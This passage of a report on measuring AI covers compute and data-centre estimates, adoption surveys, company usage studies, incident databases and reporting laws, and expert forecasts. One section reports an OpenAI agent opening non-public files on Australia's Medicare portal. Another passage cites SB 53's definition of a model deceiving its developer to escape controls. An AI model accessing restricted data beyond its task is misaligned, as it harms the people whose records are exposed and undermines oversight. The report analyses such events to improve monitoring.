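China's 15% share in the dataset is correct if the dataset covers 15% of both the Chinese and world totals. Pilz and colleagues compared their Chinese data with an outside estimate and got a coverage of 10% to 20%, the same range as for the world. This supports their view that the shares are broadly representative, but China's true share could still be quite different. It would be 30% if the dataset covered 20% of the world total and 10% of China's, and 7.5% if those figures were reversed. The United States would still lead in both of these extreme cases.

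The size of that lead also depends on the unit. In calculations with 16-bit numbers, the American systems had about five times the performance of the Chinese ones. In H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a system's performance), the American systems had 850,000 and the Chinese ones 110,000, a ratio of nearly eight. The conversion favours chips with a fast 8-bit mode, which probably explains the difference. Pilz and colleagues write that the American total is "almost 9 times" China's, which matches neither ratio.

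A system's location does not show who uses or owns it. A company in Europe can rent chips in Texas, and the owner of a data centre may have its headquarters in another country. It is therefore safer to use "hosts" for the United States' role than "controls", the word The Next Web used.

### Ranking data centres from satellite images

Epoch AI now also tracks individual AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, its researchers learn of them from news reports, company announcements and other databases, then buy satellite images. From above, an AI data centre looks much like a warehouse, but it usually has rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation. Repeated images show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs.

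The cooling equipment shows how much power the computers inside can use, since nearly all of that power turns into heat. The researchers count and measure the cooling units and fans, then estimate the cooling capacity from the specifications of hundreds of products. At Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, they saw seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The flow rate in a permit document gives almost the same figure.

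Permits provide a separate check. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often lists their number and size. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and the researchers chose 147.

Finally, the researchers estimate the number of chips by dividing the site's computing power supply by the power that each chip and its supporting equipment need. A site with 100 megawatts for computers can run about 57,000 chips if each chip uses 1,000 watts and supporting equipment adds 74% to that. When the researchers don't know the type of chip, they infer it from the owner's recent purchases.

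Epoch AI reckons that 80% of its estimates of computer power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. This may be optimistic, because its researchers checked the cooling model against some of the same data they used to adjust it. Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause a much larger error. The researchers first mistook equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model doesn't cover standard Amazon buildings, because they have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

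An error of this size matters more for a ranking than for a total. If the researchers estimate one site at 1.2 gigawatts and another at 1 gigawatt, the first has only about a 69% chance of really being larger, assuming the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI found that Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, would be the first to reach 1 gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*. Outsiders can't easily settle such disputes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis sells its model privately, while Epoch AI publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to interpret the images.

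On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The earlier dataset covered 10% to 20%. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, and sites below 100 megawatts could make up a significant share of the missing capacity. The database often can't show which AI company uses a site, or how much of it, because rental agreements tend to be secret.

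The estimate of world capacity comes from chip sales. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the chips it makes with Google in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Their computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because the newer chips were more powerful, so counting only chips would have missed part of the increase.

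### Spending, papers and patents

Spending figures are easy to find because listed companies have to publish accounts. An Epoch AI analysis from February 2026, cited by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, found that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release in 2023. This is strong evidence of a building boom, but capital budgets also pay for services other than AI, and higher chip prices would increase spending without adding computing power.

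The cost of a single site is harder to determine. Epoch AI assumes 38 billion dollars for each gigawatt of computer power, including 26 billion for servers and networks. It calculates its cost figures from its power estimates, so neither can be used to check the other. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their own cost figures are accurate to within a factor of about three. They assumed that every buyer got a 15% discount, although Microsoft reportedly got about a third off and a US national laboratory nearly half.

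Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the total cost of training frontier models grew 2.4 times a year, faster than the 1.9 times for hardware alone. Longer training runs account for part of the gap, and researchers' pay accounts for some of the rest.

Counting research used to give earlier warning than counting money, because researchers developed techniques such as deepfakes mostly in public. Citations showed which results other scientists built on, patents showed what companies wanted to protect, and staff numbers showed where the expertise was.

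These counts still describe academic research, but they are a weaker measure of frontier research now that the leading companies keep their methods to themselves. An unpublished training method gets no citations, and a company that treats it as a trade secret won't patent it. If a university researcher joins such a company and stops publishing, the paper count falls even though the research continues. Counting staff avoids that problem but doesn't show how much computing power each researcher has. A rise in papers also doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries, since AI has made papers quicker to write.

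Counts of AI models track the frontier more closely than counts of papers do. For 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives 59 notable models from the United States and 35 from China, while Stanford's AI Index report gave 50 and 30. The Panel's later count may include models that Stanford's missed. The ratio between the two countries is almost the same in both counts, so it is more reliable than either total. Neither count can include models that developers have not disclosed.

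### The EU's notification duty

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission access to training compute figures that outsiders have to guess. The act presumes that a general-purpose model offered in the EU could pose systemic risks once its training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will.

The invented model would qualify under either estimation method. Its 16,000 chips carry out $6.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations per second, so they would pass $10^{25}$ operations after about 18 days of a 60-day run. The developer would know this from its training plan before the run began, so the Commission could learn of the model well before it was finished. For a closed model, the developer's own figure could replace an estimate that might be wrong by a factor of 31.

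The Commission still has to decide whether to believe it. Its staff could make both calculations and compare them if the Commission used its other powers under the act to obtain the number of parameters, training tokens and chips. A large difference would be a reason to ask more questions. Researchers outside the Commission gain less, because the act requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk but also to protect confidential business information, so the list needn't include the compute figures.

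A fixed threshold also becomes less selective over time. Epoch AI projects that by 2030, tens to hundreds of models will exceed $10^{26}$ FLOP, which is ten times the EU's threshold. The Commission would then receive many notifications about models well behind the frontier.

### Why inputs are an unreliable guide to capability

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computing power. Suppose each year they need only a third as much as the year before. The invented model took $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train. An equally capable one would take $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ a year later and $4 \times 10^{24}$ the year after. That last model would fall below the EU's threshold, although it would be just as capable and any danger it posed would be just as great.

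Computing power used after training weakens the link further. Mythos Preview, for instance, did better in Britain's cyber tests with larger token allowances, up to 100 million. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so 100 million tokens would take the invented model $8 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, or 1/450,000 of its training compute. A user can therefore get much better results from a model with little extra compute, while the training figure in a database stays the same.

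Chip counts have a similar weakness, because training a model and running it require different hardware capabilities. The H20, a chip Nvidia designed for sale in China, has one seventh of the H100's raw computing power, but Pilz and colleagues note that it runs some models about as well because its memory is fast. National shares of raw computing power may therefore understate how much AI China can use.

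## Observing AI in use: surveys, usage records and incident reports

To find out who uses AI, what they use it for, and what goes wrong, a monitoring body can survey people, study the records that AI companies keep of their customers' conversations, or collect reports of harm. Counts of chips and data centres don't provide this information, though they do show the amount of AI that companies are preparing to supply.

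Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, argue that governments should gather all of this information and link it. An official who has only incident reports can't tell whether AI has become more dangerous to use. If reported harms double while the number of users stays the same, it probably has, but if the number of users also doubles, AI may be no more dangerous than before.

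### How many American businesses use AI

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers about 1.2 million businesses. The bureau sends it to 200,000 of them every two weeks, so each business receives it once every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*).

Until the autumn of 2025, the survey asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. A baker who used a chatbot to draft emails could reasonably answer no. The share of businesses answering yes rose by 3.9 percentage points in a year, or 68%, to just under 10%, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI use "in any of its business functions", which should include the baker's emails.

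| Survey dates | What the question asks about | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| Until autumn 2025 | AI "in producing goods or services" | Just under 10% at the end |
| From 17 November 2025 | AI "in any of its business functions" | 17.3%, rising to 24.6% |
| From 19 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI" in any business function | 24.2%, then 25.0% |

The values for the newer questions come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which compiles the bureau's results. The latest, 25.0%, is for the two weeks ending 1 November 2026.

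Most of the apparent rise in AI use between the first two series, about 80% in roughly two months, comes from the new wording. On the second question, the share grew by 7.3 points in 46 weeks, or about 0.16 points a week. At that pace, real growth over two months would be 1 to 1.5 points, but the gap between the series is nearly 8. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6* records that a government shutdown stopped data collection from 1 October to 13 November 2025, so the series do not overlap and the effect of the wording cannot be measured directly.

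Multiplying all the old figures by 1.8 wouldn't make them comparable with the new ones. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, about 12% said yes to the old question in September 2025 and about 30% said yes to the new one in early 2026, a factor of 2.5. Large companies have more departments in which someone might use AI without producing anything for sale. A better method would be to ask a random half of the sample the old question and the other half the new one for a few rounds, then calculate a separate conversion for each size of business. Without such a test, analysts should show a break in the chart where the question changed.

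### A new name for the same technology

The bureau changed the wording again after President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026. Federal agencies must now use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. The bureau tells businesses in the survey that SI is the new name for AI.

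In the first round with the new wording, the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, and the share answering no fell from 65.8% to 61.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The share answering yes slipped from 24.6% to 24.2%. Leaving out the businesses that didn't know reverses the direction of the change:

$$\frac{24.6}{24.6 + 65.8} \approx 27.2\% \qquad \frac{24.2}{24.2 + 61.9} \approx 28.1\%$$

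Nobody has established that the new name caused the confusion, and a different group of businesses answered each round. Still, a rise of 4.3 points in one round is large for a survey whose main figure usually moves by less than a point.

Figures for single industries are less steady. The share for health care and social assistance fell from 21.6% to 18.6% in January and February 2026, then rose to 21.8% two weeks later. Kent Applied therefore also averages the results over twelve weeks, which is long enough for the whole sample to answer once. In those averages, the sector's lead over businesses as a whole narrowed from 2.9 percentage points to 1.8 in less than a year.

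The survey also asks whether businesses expect to use AI within six months, and their answers have been fairly accurate so far. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI and 22% expected to within six months. The share using AI reached 20.6% in May and 21.7% by the end of June. This comparison is valid only when the forecast and the outcome come from the same question.

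### Why other surveys give much higher figures

A survey of businesses normally counts a café and a supermarket chain as one business each. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also weights businesses by their number of employees, which raises the share using AI from 18% to 32%. For example, if nine firms have five employees each, one has 500, and only the large firm uses AI, then 10% of the firms use AI, but that one firm employs 92% of the workers.

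The employment-weighted figure is the share of Americans who work for a business that uses AI, though many of them may never use it themselves. It is easy to misread as the share who use AI at work. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*, an article about the last results from the old question, described it that way when estimating that it had fallen by a percentage point to 11%.

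The article presented the fall as a sign of weak demand. Other data gave this some support, including a survey in which the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% to 37% between June and September 2025. The pause may have been real, but the very low level was due in large part to the narrowness of the question. Measured by the broader question, adoption grew by about two fifths over the following year.

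*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of senior executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted from November 2025 to January 2026. According to *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, 78% of the American firms used some form of AI, compared with 71% of the British, 65% of the German and 59% of the Australian firms. The Census Bureau's figure for American firms in the same months was 18%.

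A gap of 60 points can't reflect a real difference in what American businesses were doing. Yotzov and colleagues asked about a range of technologies, including machine learning for data processing, and their respondents were chief executives and finance directors, who may know of uses that others would miss. The choice of firms probably matters too, since even the employment-weighted Census figure is only 32%. The survey by Yotzov and colleagues is more useful for comparing Britain with Germany, because executives in all four countries answered similar questions, though on somewhat different dates.

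It also shows that a firm can report using AI without using it much or seeing any effect. The executives used AI for about an hour and a half a week on average, and 28% didn't use it at all. About nine in ten firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. A business where one person tries a chatbot once counts the same in an adoption rate as one that has rebuilt its customer service around AI.

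Payment records don't depend on how people interpret a survey question. By September 2026, more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The data appear to come from Ramp, a financial technology company that sees only its own customers' spending, so they describe those customers better than American businesses in general. They also miss employees' use of free tools and include unused subscriptions.

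### How companies study their users' conversations

An AI company knows far more about how people use its products than anyone could learn from a survey. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published an edition of its Economic Index, a study of how people use its Claude models. Earlier editions relied on samples from short periods. The March edition, for example, drew on a million conversations from 5 to 12 February, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. The company now samples conversations every day.

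A short sample can mislead if it falls in an unusual week. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US tax deadline, the share of conversations about tax was eight times its daily average in May. Personal conversations made up about 35% of the total on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, so a sample taken from Monday to Friday would understate personal use.

Anthropic has Claude answer set questions about anonymised transcripts instead of having staff read them one by one. The company described this method in its January 2026 report. The questions cover how complex the task is, whether it succeeded, how much freedom the user gave the model, and whether the purpose was work, personal or coursework. In June the company added more than 30 categories for what the user gets from the conversation. Explanations were the most common at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15%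 and guidance at 11%.

The study also compares Anthropic's ordinary chat and office tools with Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Claude rated its own autonomy on a scale from 1 to 5, and conversations in Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating a larger share of the work on the same kind of task. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in the chat tools but a single instruction in Claude Code. A survey that asks businesses whether they use AI could not show this difference, because a manager who delegates a whole task and one who works through it step by step would both answer yes.

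In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used language models to label one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on consumer ChatGPT accounts between May 2024 and mid-2025. They excluded users under 18 and people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. To check the labels, they had the same models label a public collection of conversations and compared the results with human judgements. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year, and only about 4% of messages concerned programming.

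In Anthropic's data for February 2026, by contrast, coding was the largest use of Claude, at 35%. Most of that gap probably reflects who chooses each product. OpenAI's study also left out business accounts and software that connects directly to its models, where much professional coding takes place. Neither figure measures how much people use AI for programming in general.

### When the company chooses the categories

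Anthropic counts a conversation as automated if the user gives Claude a task with little further input. That includes conversations in which the user asks for changes, such as requesting an email and then a more casual version. One could equally call these conversations collaborative, and if Anthropic did, the automated share would drop even though nobody had changed how they use Claude.

Matching conversations to occupations can also mislead, because Anthropic assigns each task to the job that usually includes it, and the person asking may have a different job. The company linked survey responses from about 9,700 users to their conversations. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of conversations, probably because managers use Claude for other things. A labour ministry that took the 4% as managers' share of users would greatly underestimate it.

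The linked survey is also biased. Anthropic excluded people with fewer than five sessions in the sample period, and only 12% of respondents were women. About 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. The respondents who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. This may be because people who already liked AI were more willing to delegate to it, which the company says it can't rule out.

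Because Claude classifies the conversations, it also grades its own answers. If the model tends to rate confident wrong answers as good, that error affects both its answers and its grades. Checking its grades against human labels would help, but outsiders can't label private conversations. They can ask people to donate their chats, which protects privacy better, but people are less likely to donate sensitive ones.

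The company also decides when to publish. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's public dashboard still listed 26 June as its last update, although the company samples conversations daily. The dashboard's categories of work, personal use and coursework don't separate a sales email from a fraudulent one. An official worried about fraud would need figures on misuse, which the company has less reason to publish.

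### Two ways to collect incidents

An incident database collects reports of harm, or near harm, involving AI systems. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts submissions from anyone. Its editors count an event as an incident if someone alleges that an AI system played a part in harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. They decide whether each report describes a new incident, adds to an existing one or falls outside this definition.

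The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to gather news articles, group the ones that seem to describe the same event, and classify the event with a language model. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, including injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. If the event could plausibly have led to such harm but didn't, it is a hazard. If a driver grabs the wheel in time to stop a self-driving car from hitting a cyclist, the AI Incident Database can list this as an incident, while the OECD's monitor should list it as a hazard. Their incident totals are therefore not comparable.

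Automatic collection is faster and cheaper, but it makes duplicates harder to control. A crash may appear in the news in March, again when the victim sues in June, and again when a court decides the case the next year. An editor can attach all these articles to one incident. Software that groups articles by date and similar wording may treat the court's decision as a new event. It can also merge two similar crashes into one. Editors make mistakes too, and they can read only so many articles, so a backlog can look like a fall in incidents.

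Stanford's AI Index counted 233 incidents from the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. That implies 149 in 2023. By 2025 the database had recorded more than 1,000 incidents in total. But the number of incidents in a database is

$$\text{recorded incidents} = \text{actual incidents} \times \text{share that someone reports}$$

If 1,000 incidents took place each year and journalists' coverage rose from 14.9% of them to 23.3%, the database would show the same increase, from 149 to 233, with no change in harm. Press attention can rise quickly after a well-known case, because editors look for similar stories and victims know whom to call.

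Researchers can try to estimate how many incidents both collections miss. If one lists 200 incidents, the other lists 300, and 100 appear in both, then a method that ecologists use for counting animals gives

$$\frac{200 \times 300}{100} = 600$$

The method assumes that appearing in one collection doesn't make an incident more likely to appear in the other. That assumption fails here because both collections depend heavily on the news and tend to include the same well-publicised cases, so the true number would probably exceed 600. Comparing press-based databases also can't show how many incidents happened inside companies and never became public.

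These collections are still useful for finding out what can go wrong. A regulator who reads twenty reports about chatbots giving harmful medical advice can learn how the failures happened without knowing how common they are. Stein and colleagues note that researchers have already used incident databases to classify AI harms. A rising number of reports is, by itself, much weaker evidence for a new law.

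### A common form and two reporting laws

The OECD published a common reporting framework in 2025 so that different organisations could describe incidents in the same way. Its 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, cover matters such as the type and severity of harm, the people affected, the economic sector and the AI system. The framework doesn't oblige anyone to report, but if an Australian hospital and a French regulator both used it, an analyst could combine their reports without guessing whether "serious" meant the same thing to both. The proposed Global AI Observatory would include an international incident database, which would need a form of this kind.

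The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities once its rules on those systems take effect. Providers will normally have to report within 15 days of learning of an incident, but the limit is 10 days after a death and 2 days after serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must separately report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

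California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include theft of a model or loss of control over it, if either causes death or injury. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially raises such a risk.

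Neither law has yet produced a public series of figures, though the Californian office must publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027. The first numbers will need careful reading because a company with good internal monitoring will find more incidents than a careless one, and the reporting deadline runs only from discovery. If one developer files ten reports and another files none, the second may have safer models, or its staff may not be looking for incidents.

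### What governments could ask companies for

Incident reports also don't show how much people use a system, so a government can't calculate a failure rate from them alone. Stein and colleagues list data that governments could request, drawing on what regulators collect in other industries. Model hosts, the companies that run models on their servers, hold much of this data, and application developers hold the rest.

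| Data | Who usually holds it | How a government could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users and volume of use | Model hosts | Track where AI use is growing |
| Use by economic sector | Model hosts | Find critical sectors that depend on very few models |
| Use by region | Model hosts | Compare AI use with local economic results |
| Minutes of downtime | Model hosts | Prepare for failures of widely used models |
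| Intended use, such as screening job applicants | Application developers | Decide which uses to examine first |
| Use of tools, such as a web browser | Application developers | Judge how far systems can act on their own |

Suppose a regulator receives 30 complaints about discrimination by AI recruitment software one year and 45 the next. If the software processed 3 million applications in the first year and 9 million in the second, complaints fell from 10 per million applications to 5, so the rise in the total does not show that the software became more likely to discriminate. The regulator might still want to act, because 45 people complained and others may not have known that software rejected them.

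Companies may object that usage figures by sector or region would show competitors where to find customers. Stein and colleagues accept this but point out that the same information could encourage competition. Privacy is harder to protect because people type personal details into chatbots, so the researchers suggest anonymised analysis or asking users to donate data. Britain's Office for National Statistics already receives combined figures from payment companies, and the Digital Economy Act 2017 lets it require businesses to submit specific data. A government could use either arrangement for AI.

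Large cloud companies can report how much customers use the open-weight models they host, but these reports would miss businesses and individuals who run the models on their own computers. If a new reporting duty pushed some users towards private hosting, official figures could fall while actual use grew.

Governments have adopted these proposals more readily for incidents than for use. The EU act and SB 53 make some incident reports compulsory, and the EU act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor the systems' performance after sale. Neither law requires regular public figures on AI use by sector or region. Anthropic voluntarily publishes some of these figures, including breakdowns for every US state and hundreds of occupations. But it could stop, and governments can't combine its figures with those of a competitor that uses different categories.

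### The files on the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event.

A survey couldn't have caught this access, because a business can only report what it knows. A usage study would probably have missed it too. If a company sampled 1% of all sessions, it would have a 1% chance of including this one, and a classifier that labels sessions as work or personal wouldn't flag it anyway. The incident databases depend mainly on published reports, so they had nothing to collect until someone disclosed the access. Whether the OECD's monitor should then list it as an incident or a hazard would depend on what was in the files and whether opening them violated anyone's rights.

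OpenAI discovered the access in August, at least 44 days after it happened, and told the government 10 to 40 days after the discovery. Finding the access therefore took longer than reporting it. A 15-day reporting limit from discovery would have brought the notice forward by at most 25 days, to 16 August if OpenAI made the discovery on 1 August. If OpenAI made the discovery after 26 August, the actual notice would have met the deadline.

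Also, neither law is likely to have required a report. Opening files without permission meets SB 53's definition of an incident only if it involved one of the more extreme events on the law's list. The EU's definition requires serious harm or a breach of EU rules, and the portal was Australian.

Records made on the day of the access offered the best chance of catching it sooner. OpenAI could have automatically checked its agents' logs for attempts to open restricted pages on government sites, and the portal's operator could have checked the portal's logs for unusual requests. Either check might have raised an alarm within hours, but only if someone had set it up to recognise this kind of access and staff were ready to respond. An Australian monitoring body without the power to inspect OpenAI's logs would have had to rely on the portal's.

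Stein and colleagues recommended in 2024 that governments support standards for logging what agents do, and for identifiers that let a website recognize an agent and the developer responsible for it. If the portal's records had included such an identifier, the operator could have contacted OpenAI in June. An agent that ignores the limits of its task might also fail to identify itself, so the developer's systems would have to attach the identifier to every request automatically.

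## Forecasting where the technology is going

Surveys, usage records and incident reports describe the past. A government that starts drafting a law today also needs to estimate what AI will be able to do when the law takes effect, perhaps three years later. Forecasters can extend a past trend, question a panel of experts, pool predictions from anyone who wants to contribute, or write scenarios. Enough of the forecast dates have now passed for researchers to compare the predictions with what happened.

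Many of these forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

### Extending a trend

A quantity that starts at $h_0$ and doubles every $d$ months reaches $h_0 \times 2^{t/d}$ after $t$ months. If the starting value is METR's February 2026 estimate of a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, the projection for February 2027 depends on which past models the forecaster uses to calculate the doubling time.

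| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Doublings in a year | Horizon in February 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's fit to models released since 2024 | 4.1 | 206 hours |
| Four months | Close to METR's fit since 2023 | 3.0 | 96 hours |
| Seven months | Close to METR's fit since 2019 | 1.7 | 39 hours |

The three projections are about five weeks, two and a half weeks and one week, counting 40 hours to a week, so the choice of fitting period makes a fivefold difference. The starting value is even less certain, because the two ends of METR's confidence interval differ by a factor of 13. But the fastest and slowest projections differ by that much after about 19 months, so the doubling time matters most for a forecast of three or four years.

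Nine months after the starting date, the three rates give about 101, 57 and 29 hours. METR's November result, roughly a working week, lies between the two slower projections but comes from a different set of tasks.

Simple extrapolation can forecast as well as skilled people do. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research organisation, ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast risks to humanity and related trends. They included subject experts and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting competitions. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. On those, individual participants did no better than a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The institute says this is partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or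 unlikely events that didn't happen.

A trend line doesn't show why a quantity has been growing, so a forecast based on it can fail when the cause changes. The power needed by the largest AI supercomputer has recently doubled every year, and at that rate it would rise from about 300 megawatts in March 2025 to nearly 10 gigawatts in 2030. If developers can't get that much power, growth that depends on ever larger systems will slow. Growth can also become faster than the trend, for example if AI models take over enough AI research to speed it up. Some measures also have a maximum, so a benchmark score that rises from 20% to 40% to 80% can't double again.

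### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to find out what experts expect and how their views change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. In the first three surveys, 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also asks the same questions of 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

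Each monthly survey has five or six questions. For a quantity such as a benchmark score, panellists usually give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. They also explain their reasoning. Experts get $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first surveys.

Only about 7% of the people on the institute's recruitment lists completed a survey. Of those who did, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of the people invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of the people invited. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for these differences and found that the results hardly changed. But weighting can't correct for differences within a group. If the laboratory staff who know most about unreleased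 models decline, giving their colleagues' answers more weight won't replace what they know.

The institute resolves most questions with outside data and others by asking the panel itself. One early question asked what percentage of panellists would say at the end of 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average expert answered 23% for rapid, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But the two can differ. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and thinks 90% of the panel would recognise it if it came and 5% would claim to see it if it didn't. Her correct answer is

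$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 13.5\%$$

According to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, readers pointed out the mistake and the institute corrected its wording. Murphy defended the question itself, saying it lets the institute reward accuracy where no official statistic exists.

### What the panel expected in 2026

The eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results. The median expert gave 2050 as the year of AGI, and the median superforecaster 2047. Both dates come with demanding conditions:

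- The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.
- More than half of the panel must agree that such a system exists.
- The date assumes that all this happens before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance.

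Because of the last condition, the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about half of 80%, or 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The median conditional estimates were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which puts that point around 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians that may come from different people. The same method gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, which a government would be unwise to ignore.

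The panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling time of

$$\frac{255\text{ days}}{\log_2(3.4/1.5)} \approx 216\text{ days}$$

That is a doubling time of about seven months, roughly the long-run rate since 2019. METR's faster doubling times for recent models, 131 and 89 days, would have given about 6 and 11 hours if the 80% horizon grew as fast as the 50% one. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

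The experts' longer forecast implies a much sharper slowdown. They gave an even chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, while the superforecasters said 2028. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes only 2.4 doublings, so on the experts' forecast each doubling would take 18 to 23 months. The experts may have had good reasons to expect such a slowdown, or they may have chosen a plausible-sounding year without working out the doubling time it implied.

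Because the panel keeps the same members, the institute can tell whether a shift in forecasts comes from people changing their minds or from different people answering. It compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both the first and eighth surveys, nine months apart. On the rating scale, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people's ratings changed by less than one point, despite rapid progress in AI between the surveys.

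### A survey that took 21 months to publish

AI Impacts, a research group in California, surveys a much larger sample at longer intervals. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023, and 2,052 people replied, of whom 1,580 were eligible.

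Survey respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest survey.

AI Impacts published the results of its previous survey much faster. It ran that survey in October 2023, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and posted the results, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), on 5 January 2024. This time, the best models gained about 25 points on Epoch AI's index between the survey responses and publication. The 2042 date therefore reflects the views of people who had not yet seen most of the models discussed in this report, rather than the views of researchers in September 2026.

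The researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, doubled from 5% to 10% between the last two surveys. Because of the delay, officials looking for the latest figure from this series throughout 2025 and most of 2026 would still have found 5%. A smaller survey published within weeks may be more useful to them than a large one published after two years, unless they mainly want to study the long-run trend.

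The survey also probably includes too few of the people closest to the newest models. This problem gets worse with time because frontier companies are publishing less in the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names.

### Scoring forecasts

Open platforms let anyone make predictions and then score them. The simplest common rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores

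$$(0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.04 \quad \text{if the event happens}$$

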